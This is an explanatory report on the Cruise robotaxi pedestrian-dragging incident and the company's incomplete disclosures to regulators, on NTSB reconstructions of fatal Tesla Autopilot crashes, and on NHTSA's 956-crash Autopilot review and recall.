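Keeping the driverless cars in service was arguably a worse decision than anything Cruise said or left out that day. The company's engineers had just established that a robotaxi had driven off with a person underneath it, and other cars with the same software were carrying passengers. Even if a repeat was unlikely, a short pause would have done Cruise little harm, and Koopman thinks it would have earned the company some credibility. The cars stayed on California's roads for three more weeks.

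### What Cruise told each audience

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at each official briefing, let it "speak for itself", and then answer any questions. The table shows what happened and lists the written reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order required at the time. The filing dates come from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 agreement that settled the agency's complaint about those reports.

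| Audience or report | Date in 2023 | What Cruise showed or said |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 3 October | A clip that ended at the robotaxi's impact, and a statement that the car had then stopped at once |
| NHTSA briefing | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | A video that cut out before the dragging, which nobody mentioned; the full video followed at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV briefing | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | A video whose length is in dispute; nobody mentioned the dragging |
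| City transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times, with answers to questions about the dragging |
| One-day report to NHTSA | 3 October | Nothing about the dragging |
| Ten-day report to NHTSA | 11 October | "No updates", and the same account as before |
| Thirty-day report to NHTSA | 3 November | The car tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward" |

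The press received the least accurate account. Cruise's communications staff did not know they were wrong when they wrote that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. Senior leaders knew by 6:45 a.m. but decided not to change the public statement. One participant said they feared losing credibility if they edited it. Staff kept giving reporters the false account well into the afternoon, and Cruise did not drop it until 13 October, after Forbes had reported the dragging, citing a local politician.

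At the NHTSA briefing, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. During one showing, he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise explained what the missing part showed, although notes from their preparatory meeting described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly".

That morning, an NHTSA official had replied to Cruise's offer of a briefing with a written request for information on how the car was controlled both before the crash and "following impact". Cruise's video failed at the relevant moment, so it did not provide that information. Cruise's staff later argued that NHTSA could have asked for it, although the official's request had already done so.

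City officials learned the most. Cruise trusted them least, and its head of government affairs had complained that the city's transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". But this time the video played properly, and the officials quickly asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the footage. The second movement was hard to miss for anyone who saw the whole video, and one of them described it as a "jolt of lightning".

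Cruise telephoned the CPUC. In a declaration filed by the CPUC (2023), its analyst stated under oath that a Cruise employee told her the car had stopped immediately, and that he did not offer her any video. The employee remembers offering it, and an internal comment of 10 October, written before the dispute arose, supports his account. He agrees that he did not mention the dragging.

### The dispute over the DMV briefing

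The DMV's account of its briefing contradicts Cruise's. In its suspension order, the department said that the footage ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. It learned of that movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees who attended believed Wood had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer showed that he had the full video at the time but did not establish that he had played it to the end.

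On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a longer film made from other camera angles, and an official objected that it was not the nine-camera video the department had already seen. The remark doesn't settle whether Cruise had shown the department the full video, because Luu's notes list two shorter clips that also had nine camera views. The DMV could be remembering a shorter clip, or the full video could have frozen at an unfortunate moment. Wood apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" straight after the meeting, which makes a freeze plausible.

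Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Wood had tried to play the full video, but thought the question did not matter, because nobody told the DMV about the dragging. At most, Wood may have mentioned that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", a term an official could have recognised without knowing that a woman was under the car.

Some employees said colleagues were relieved afterwards. One had heard that a participant said, in effect, "we dodged a bullet". This is hearsay, but if the account is right, somebody at Cruise knew that day that the regulator had missed the dragging and chose not to correct the regulator.

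### The Quinn Emanuel review and its limits

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October 2023, the day after the suspension. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, some more than once, and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and internal chat messages. It did not interview any of the regulators.

The firm strongly criticised Cruise's management for poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. No senior person took charge of the briefings, different people attended different meetings, and some of Cruise's government affairs officials went into meetings without knowing about the dragging. But the firm found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators.

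The best evidence for that finding is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city the same afternoon. A company trying to hide the dragging from every regulator would be very unlikely to do that. But this is weaker evidence against the possibility that staff shared the video without mentioning the dragging and hoped nobody would ask about it.

Smith objects that Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise's parent company, General Motors, as well as for Cruise. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors' own. It mentioned that General Motors had urged Cruise to include the dragging in the thirty-day report, but it didn't name anyone or quote a message. Readers therefore cannot tell when General Motors learned of the omission or how hard it pressed Cruise. Smith also notes that the layoffs had made some witnesses unavailable.

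Smith criticizes Cruise's statements to the press more strongly than the firm did, arguing that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. The record supports him, since the company's leaders knew the true sequence of events, discussed whether to correct their statement and decided against it.

Luu, by contrast, considers such behaviour normal in the technology industry and thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. That may well be true, and it would help to explain why so few people at Cruise saw a problem. But a company that puts two-tonne cars on public streets has different obligations from one that runs a website.

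The written reports to NHTSA were the most serious matter legally. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. Koopman points to chat messages in which Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director approved the draft. The deputy general counsel had attended that morning's preparatory meeting, and the notes attribute the "biggest issue" remark to her.

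For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian. A colleague said there was none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, and the paralegal refiled the old account without a lawyer reviewing it. Some Cruise staff argued that the reports needed to cover only the collision. But NHTSA asks on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", which makes that view hard to defend.

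In November 2024 Cruise admitted a federal criminal charge over the one-day report. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the offence as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The admission is evidence against reading the Quinn Emanuel review as clearing Cruise.

The two findings can both be true. When Cruise announced the review, it said the finding on intent applied to the oral briefings of 3 October, whereas the charge concerned a written report. Cruise also made its admission in a negotiated settlement, so no court tested what any individual had intended. Still, the company accepted responsibility for an offence that includes intent, so its lawyers' earlier conclusion deserves less weight.

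### Why regulators treated the omission as a safety matter

Regulators rely heavily on what the operator tells them, and after a serious crash they have to decide quickly whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving. Without the missing few seconds, the robotaxi appeared only to have braked hard for a woman whom another driver had thrown into its path, when in fact it had then driven off with her underneath.

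The DMV therefore gave two reasons for suspending Cruise on 24 October. One was that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. The other was the omission, which the department said had made it harder to evaluate the vehicles' safety and put the public at risk.

The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) similarly explains that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it without intending to, if it omits facts essential to understanding an event. On that view, whether Cruise intended to mislead, the question Quinn Emanuel focused on, was largely irrelevant, because Cruise had misinformed the commission about how safely its cars behaved after a collision.

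The omission probably delayed the DMV's suspension. Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October, and the suspension came 11 days later. If the DMV had received the video on 3 October and taken just as long, the cars would have been off the road by mid-October.

Disclosure would not have guaranteed a quick response, however. NHTSA had the full video on the first afternoon, before Cruise filed the one-day report, but did not open its investigation until 16 October. According to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024), the agency found the omission by watching the video. An agency that receives thousands of crash reports can't study footage of every crash, so it needs the written accounts to decide which ones to examine more closely.

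Cruise's earlier reports to NHTSA also had smaller gaps, and after reviewing them the company added necessary details to four. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so they do not suggest a pattern of hidden serious crashes. But the gaps are a reason for caution about crash statistics that rely on companies' own descriptions.

### Penalties and closure

The DMV's suspension took effect immediately. It also suspended Cruise's CPUC authority to carry passengers in driverless cars, because that authority depended on the DMV's permit. Cruise could still test in California with a person behind the wheel. To regain its driverless permit, it would have had to explain, among other things, why it had not shared complete and unedited data at first.

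The CPUC's case depended on the 15 days it had gone without a full account from Cruise. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024. In a ruling published by the CPUC, the judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each day. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and Claims Journal (2024) reported in June that the commission had approved the settlement, in which Cruise also agreed to provide additional collision reports. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident*, 2024), so the fullest public account of Cruise's conduct is still the one that Cruise and General Motors paid for.

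NHTSA's consent order, signed on 26 September 2024, imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage in each postal district, its software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its own safety. The order was to run for two years, with a possible third. The mileage reports supplied data that the Standing General Order did not require.

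Under the Justice Department's agreement, Cruise had to pay a further $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. In return, prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years and could resume it if the company broke the terms. They gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation and for parting with the employees it had identified as responsible.

Vogt resigned in November 2023. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff in December. Cruise also cancelled its plans to expand.

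The three government penalties total about $2.1 million, far less than Cruise's settlement with the injured woman. Losing the permit did much more damage. Koopman writes that the failure to disclose the dragging, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. He may be right, but the DMV's first ground for suspension, the car's behaviour, would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning.

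General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It then moved Cruise's engineers to its work on driver assistance.

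## Fatal Autopilot crashes reconstructed by the NTSB

The NTSB has reconstructed three fatal crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit an obstacle and the driver did nothing to prevent it. They happened in Williston, Florida, in May 2016; Mountain View, California, in March 2018; and Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. A fourth crash, in Culver City, California, in January 2018, injured nobody but was the NTSB's first case of a Tesla on Autopilot hitting a fire engine.

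### Williston: 25 seconds of hands in 37 minutes

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane rural highway with a wide median. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path into a side road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and passed underneath, losing its roof. The driver, who was alone, died.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a crash between a Tesla and a truck on a clear day, on a dry, straight road. Either driver could have seen the other up to 10.4 seconds before the impact. The truck driver should have given way, and the police cited him for failing to. The Tesla driver did not brake or steer. His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

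Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and the longest gap between detections was nearly six minutes. It also displayed seven messages to hold the wheel, six of which were followed by a chime. It never reached the second, louder chime. The equal numbers of detections and messages suggest that he touched the wheel only when prompted, which was enough to reset the warnings.

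The car's data contain no sign that its sensors identified the truck. Autopilot did not slow down, the collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. As with the Cruise robotaxi, nothing had broken. Carmakers at the time designed emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of those NHTSA consulted had designed theirs to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. The agency closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

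The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

The NTSB inferred overreliance from the way the driver had used Autopilot throughout the trip. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, though two devices were too damaged to rule out, and the NTSB acknowledges that it could not determine why he was inattentive. The inference is reasonable, since few people would let go of the wheel for minutes at a time in a car they did not trust, but it is not direct evidence about the last ten seconds before the crash.

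### Mountain View and Culver City: failures on the right kind of road

On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X south on the US-101 freeway. He was in the lane next to the far left lane, which was about to split off as an exit ramp. Autopilot was on when the car moved left into the gore, the paved wedge between the diverging lanes, and hit the end of the concrete barrier there at about 71 mph. An earlier crash had wrecked the barrier's crash attenuator, a device that crumples to absorb an impact, and the state had not repaired it. Huang died in hospital.

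Autopilot created the danger at Mountain View, whereas at Williston it had failed to respond to another driver's mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as, first, Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of "system limitations". It then cites Huang's lack of response, which it attributes to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

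According to TechYes' *Tesla autopilot fatal crash ntsb report*, which relays the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash.

The Culver City crash, two months earlier, also happened on a freeway. A Tesla Model S was following another vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a fire engine parked across the lane. The Tesla's software no longer detected anything ahead, so the car accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* records a collision warning half a second before the car hit the fire engine at 31 mph. Automatic braking did not activate. The driver, who had been having coffee and a bagel, never saw the fire engine. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes, and the car had detected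 his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time.

Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the vehicle in front moved out of the way. The driver told investigators that he had not read the manual.

### Delray Beach: the same crash again

Just before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on US 441 in Delray Beach went under a truck that was crossing the highway from a farm's access road. The crash closely resembled the one in Williston, but Autopilot had been on for a much shorter time. The table is based on the Williston report and the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The speed limit and the details of the last ten seconds at Delray Beach come from Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*.

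| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with side roads and driveways | Divided highway with access roads |
| Truck | Turned left across the car's lanes | Crossed the car's lanes at about 11 mph without stopping at a stop sign |
| Car's speed | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
| Autopilot in use | 37 minutes of the trip | About the last 10 seconds |
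| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | Not detected for just under 8 seconds before impact |
| Driver's response | None | None |
| Distance travelled after impact | About 910 feet | About 1,680 feet |

*Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot* (Levin, 2019) reports preliminary data showing that the car was traveling at about 68 mph when it struck the trailer, so the software cannot have braked much, if at all. Almost three years after the Williston crash, a newer Tesla model failed to stop for the same sort of obstacle.

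The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

Tesla told *Consumer Reports* that the driver had taken his hands off the wheel immediately after engaging Autopilot and had not used the system earlier in the trip (*Tesla Driver in Fatal March Crash Was Using Autopilot, NTSB Says*). This makes the evidence for overreliance weaker than at Williston. People also look away for several seconds in cars with no automation, and ten seconds is too short a time to grow complacent, although he may have formed the habit on earlier trips.

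But the interval was also too short for a hands-off warning to have helped much. A European rule that the NTSB cited in its Williston report was to require a first warning after 15 seconds, and even that would have come too late. He might have survived if the software had not let him turn on Autopilot on that road. He could still have looked away while steering himself, but he would have had more reason to watch the road.

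### The case for enforcing a design domain in software

According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was intended for limited-access highways, but US-27A and US 441 both had cross traffic and so did not qualify. The NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the software enforces, from soft constraints, which are advice to the driver. Autopilot had a hard constraint requiring a fastened seat belt, but the type of road was only a soft constraint, so a driver could engage the system wherever it detected adequate lane markings.

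Tesla's software used map data to classify roads and cap the car's speed, but not to decide whether Autopilot should be available. Earlier in his trip, the Williston driver had used a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classed it as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph there.

Tesla's "preferred" category also did not match the manual, which advised using Autopilot on limited-access roads. The category included divided roads, where trucks can still cross despite the median. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to preferred roads, the system would still have been available at Williston. Preventing its use there would have required restricting it to limited-access roads.

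Such a restriction is attractive because it does not depend on the driver paying attention or the software recognising a truck. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, so it was safest to prevent its use on roads that had any. NTSB board member Christopher Hart added in a concurring statement that the manual's wording was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway, and that very few owners read the manual.

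Restricting Autopilot to its intended domain would not have prevented the other two crashes, because they happened on freeways, which were within that domain. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise, whose hands-free mode works only on certain mapped, limited-access highways. Both cars were on such highways when they hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Enforcing a domain therefore removes some hazards, but the driver still has to watch for others.

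### Why steering torque is a poor measure of attention

Autopilot checked drivers' attention with a torque sensor, which the weight of a hand on the wheel was enough to trigger. The NTSB found torque a poor measure of attention because driving is mainly a visual task. The clearest example is the Mountain View crash, in which the car detected Huang's hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute, while he was probably distracted by a game.

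The sensor may also miss a hand that is there. The Culver City driver said he had kept a light touch on the wheel while resting his hand on his knee, yet the car detected nothing for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. His account may not be reliable, since a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device. (He denied using his phone, and the records show no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash.)

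In the Williston crash, the car detected that nobody was holding the wheel, but its software was set to allow this. Above 45 mph, a driver could go one to five minutes without touching the wheel before the first warning. At lower speeds, the car gave no warning unless it was cornering hard enough.

Tesla tightened these limits in September 2016. On divided highways above 45 mph, the first warning came after three minutes behind another vehicle, or two minutes with a clear road ahead. Repeated warnings shut off Autosteer. A car at 70 mph still travels more than two miles in two minutes. In slow traffic, the allowance was ten minutes, and the Culver City driver was within it when he hit the fire engine.

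A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention, and General Motors was already introducing one in 2017, but a camera system can still mistake a distracted driver for an attentive one. In the last five seconds before one of the BlueCruise crashes, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in three brief glances. Each glance reset the distraction timer, so the system treated him as attentive. Investigators then tested Ford's system with a driver looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, the system recorded this as looking through the windscreen.

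Better sensors therefore have to come with stricter rules about what counts as attention. Even then, a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, which researchers have studied in experiments.

### What the NTSB recommended and how manufacturers answered

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and the American businesses of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo build in safeguards that limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying these safeguards. It also recommended that the manufacturers find a better way to sense whether drivers are engaged and alert those who are not.

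By August 2019, five of the six manufacturers had told the NTSB what their systems did to keep drivers engaged and how the companies might improve them. The NTSB classed those responses as acceptable. It noted in its Culver City report that Tesla had not replied.

Tesla differed from the other manufacturers less in its cars than in its correspondence with the NTSB. In 2020, the NTSB repeated the engagement recommendation to six manufacturers whose systems still relied on steering torque alone. It could rate a response "acceptable" if the manufacturer had a credible plan but no finished product.

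In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, wrote to Elon Musk, complaining that Tesla had not responded in four years. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reports that she objected to Tesla now letting customers test Full Self-Driving on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind the three fatal crashes. Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* reports that, according to the letter, other carmakers had answered quickly.

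In 2026 the NTSB still listed its recommendation on driver engagement as open. It rated the responses from five manufacturers acceptable and the response from a sixth unacceptable. It did not name the sixth, which is most likely Tesla. NHTSA reviewed 956 Autopilot crashes, and Tesla recalled the system in 2023.

### The driver's fault and the design's fault

Tesla has maintained that Autopilot only assists a driver, who must pay attention and be ready to intervene at any time. The facts support much of this defence. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions, including an instruction to keep both hands on the wheel at all times. Both Florida drivers were speeding. The NTSB found that the Williston driver had enough time to prevent the crash, and reached a similar conclusion about the Culver City driver.

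The NTSB lists driver inattention or distraction among the causes of all four crashes. But it responds to Tesla that a crash can have several causes, and that a manufacturer who relies on a human supervisor has to consider how people actually behave. Decades of research had found that people are poor at monitoring automation. If the software also lets a driver go for minutes without touching the wheel, inattention is foreseeable, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

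This is the better argument, because Tesla's software let drivers disregard the company's warnings. Drivers were instructed in the manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but Autopilot stayed on for 37 minutes with the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. A driver who had done this on many trips without trouble would have learned that the instruction did not matter much.

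The NTSB identifies the causes of a crash but does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. How to divide legal responsibility between Tesla and the driver is a separate question, which a jury later had to decide in a case over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida.

### What the reconstructions leave out

The NTSB investigates few crashes, usually severe ones or ones that raise a new safety question. Many drivers may have used Autopilot on roads like US-27A with their hands off the wheel and arrived safely, or steered the car back when it drifted towards a barrier, but there are no reports of those trips. Three deaths therefore do not establish how often Autopilot fails, or whether it causes more crashes than it prevents.

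The crashes support narrow conclusions about Autopilot's design. A single trip is enough to prove that the software let a driver use Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, or go nearly six minutes without hands on the wheel.

The investigators also depended on Tesla for much of their evidence. After the Williston crash, only Tesla had the software to retrieve and interpret the car's data, and the NTSB concluded that outsiders could not analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. The NTSB's team did not set out until more than two months after the crash, when the truck's tractor was already back in service.

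In 2017 the NTSB also asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report how many miles people drive with these systems switched on. The Standing General Order does not require this, and in March 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified NHTSA's action as unacceptable.

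## NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes and the recall

The Culver City crash was the earliest of 11 that led NHTSA to open an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021. In each crash, a Tesla hit a vehicle at an emergency scene. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and Tesla had recalled two million cars. The same day, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

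### From fire engines to inattentive drivers

The first stage, a preliminary evaluation numbered PE21020, covered about 765,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by warnings such as flashing lights, flares, road cones and an illuminated arrow board. An attentive driver would have little trouble seeing most of these scenes.

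In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. By then the case covered 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, because NHTSA had dropped one of the original 11 and found six more. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, where there was video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Eleven of the crashes had usable vehicle data, and none of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet all eleven cars had detected hands on the wheel, and only two drivers had received an alert in the last five minutes.

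All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the type of road Tesla recommended for Autosteer, so a block on using it elsewhere would not have prevented them. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. (The 30-second window in NHTSA's reporting order is there to catch such crashes.)

NHTSA also examined 191 crashes of other kinds and discarded 85 because of outside factors or missing information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be that Autopilot was on in conditions the manual warned about, such as cross traffic, rain or ice.

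These findings shifted the investigation from collisions with emergency vehicles to whether Autopilot kept drivers engaged. In *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said that a person can easily have a hand on the wheel and be "completely disengaged from driving". He thought the agency had come close to saying that Tesla's method of checking driver engagement was defective.

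NHTSA also took the legal position at this stage that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design or operation. Tesla therefore could not end the case just by showing that drivers had ignored the manual.

### How NHTSA sorted the crashes

In the final review, investigators examined 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022 in depth, using video from the cars' cameras, event data recorders, data logs and other material. For another 510, from August 2022 to the end of August 2023, they relied mainly on the accounts Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order, with video and logs for only some. The table is based on NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

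| Group | Detailed analysis | Supplemental analysis | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
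| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Not used: test version of FSD | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Not used: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

The 956 crashes are those in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or shortly before. NHTSA based its findings on the first three groups, a total of 467 crashes. Thirteen of these were fatal, killing 14 people, and all 13 were frontal crashes. NHTSA did not base its findings on the other 16 fatal crashes in the table.

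(NHTSA also attributes 49 injuries to the 211 frontal crashes. Its own table gives that number for the 143 in the detailed analysis and has no injury count for the other 68, so the true total is probably higher.)

The 510 later crashes are weaker evidence, because Tesla wrote most of the accounts. When video and logs were missing, NHTSA based its confidence on Tesla's list of what material existed. Tesla was also slow to report. In *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), NHTSA opened an audit of numerous crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crash, most of them due within one or five days of Tesla learning of it. But a company is unlikely to exaggerate its product's part in its own crashes, so any bias probably favours Tesla. NHTSA says the two analyses led to similar conclusions, but its figures on how long drivers could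 see a hazard come only from the first.

### How long drivers had, and what they did with it

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes analyzed in detail, investigators could measure how long before impact the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
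| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. A car at 70 mph covers about 510 feet in five seconds and needs roughly 230 feet to stop under hard braking on a dry road. The driver can therefore take about 2.7 seconds to react and still stop short of a stationary obstacle without steering. A driver who took longer to react would hit it at a much reduced speed.

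NHTSA could establish the driver's response in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

The agency did not publish how these two sets of crashes overlap, so the 82% cannot be applied directly to the 59. But if both sets come from the 143 frontal crashes, as they appear to, the minimum overlap can be calculated. About 24 of the 135 drivers braked a second or more before impact, and another eight crashes have no data on the driver's response. Even if all 32 of these crashes were among the 59, that leaves 27 in which the driver had five seconds or more to respond but did not brake before the last second. The real number is probably a good deal higher.

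One example is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway, much as in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid the crash. In March 2023, another Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

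Any set of crashes will include many drivers who reacted late, because those who reacted in time did not crash, so late braking alone does not show that Autopilot was at fault. NHTSA published no comparable figures for manually driven cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, defines the frontal group as collisions with "adequate time for an attentive driver" to avoid or soften the impact, and the agency had already excluded crashes that were another vehicle's fault. The group was therefore selected partly for being avoidable, and the 59 out of 109 is not an estimate for all frontal crashes on Autopilot.

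NHTSA found that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" the criteria by which Autopilot judged whether a driver was engaged, so an inattentive driver could meet those criteria. If the drivers had been ignoring repeated alarms, Tesla could reasonably have blamed them for most of what followed.

### Cruise control without steering

The 111 override crashes happened differently. If a driver using Autopilot turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off, on the assumption that the driver wanted to steer, but the adaptive cruise control stayed on.

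A driver who meant to take over would notice nothing odd, but a driver could also cross the threshold by accident. The car then held its speed with nobody steering it, drifted out of its lane and usually left the road. In 43 of the 55 override crashes in the detailed analysis, the car crashed less than five seconds after the automated steering cut out. Engineers call this mistake "mode confusion" because the driver is wrong about which functions are on.

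Autopilot's check that drivers were paying attention may have made such accidents more likely. Drivers had to apply a little torque to the wheel, but slightly too much cancelled the automated steering. The two thresholds were different, but a driver who tugged the wheel occasionally without watching the road could easily fail to notice crossing the second one.

Driver inattention explains the 145 low-traction crashes less well. In these crashes, the car lost its grip, typically on a wet road, left its lane almost at once and often hit a barrier. Even an alert driver might not have regained control. NHTSA objected that Autopilot was available in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend it, so these crashes are evidence about Autopilot's operational design domain more than about driver monitoring.

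### What other makers did differently

NHTSA asked twelve other manufacturers for data on their Level 2 systems and tested some of the systems itself. It concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined a weak driver engagement system with permissive operation.

A weak attention check and a system that is easy to switch on and does much of the driving would each be less of a problem alone. The NTSB found that several other carmakers also relied on steering torque to check for attention in 2020. A weak check does less harm in a system that plainly needs the driver's help all the time, or that works only on a few mapped highways. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which gave people confidence in it, and the car did little to check whether that confidence had made them inattentive.

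Autopilot differed most clearly from the other systems NHTSA tested in how it responded to manual steering. When a driver tried to adjust the course by hand, Autopilot resisted, and if the driver persisted, Autosteer shut off. In the other systems, lane centring gave way while the driver steered and then resumed by itself, so drivers could make small corrections whenever they liked. Having to overcome the resistance and then switch Autosteer back on discouraged Tesla drivers from steering. The design also contributed to the override crashes, since the other systems would have resumed steering automatically.

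NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Most competitors used words such as "assist" or "team" instead.

NHTSA's closing document describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The crashes are good evidence of what the system could not do, but NHTSA inferred drivers' expectations from the system's design, its name and how drivers behaved. Testing that inference would require asking drivers. Readers also have to take the agency's comparison of Tesla with other makers largely on trust, because its summary gives no results for individual makers.

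### Whether crashes without mileage can prove a defect

None of these counts comes with a measure of exposure, such as miles driven with Autopilot on. One objection is therefore that NHTSA collected many bad outcomes without showing that Autopilot had made them more common. Two million cars will have hundreds of crashes with any system or none, and inattentive people also drive ordinary cars into the backs of parked lorries.

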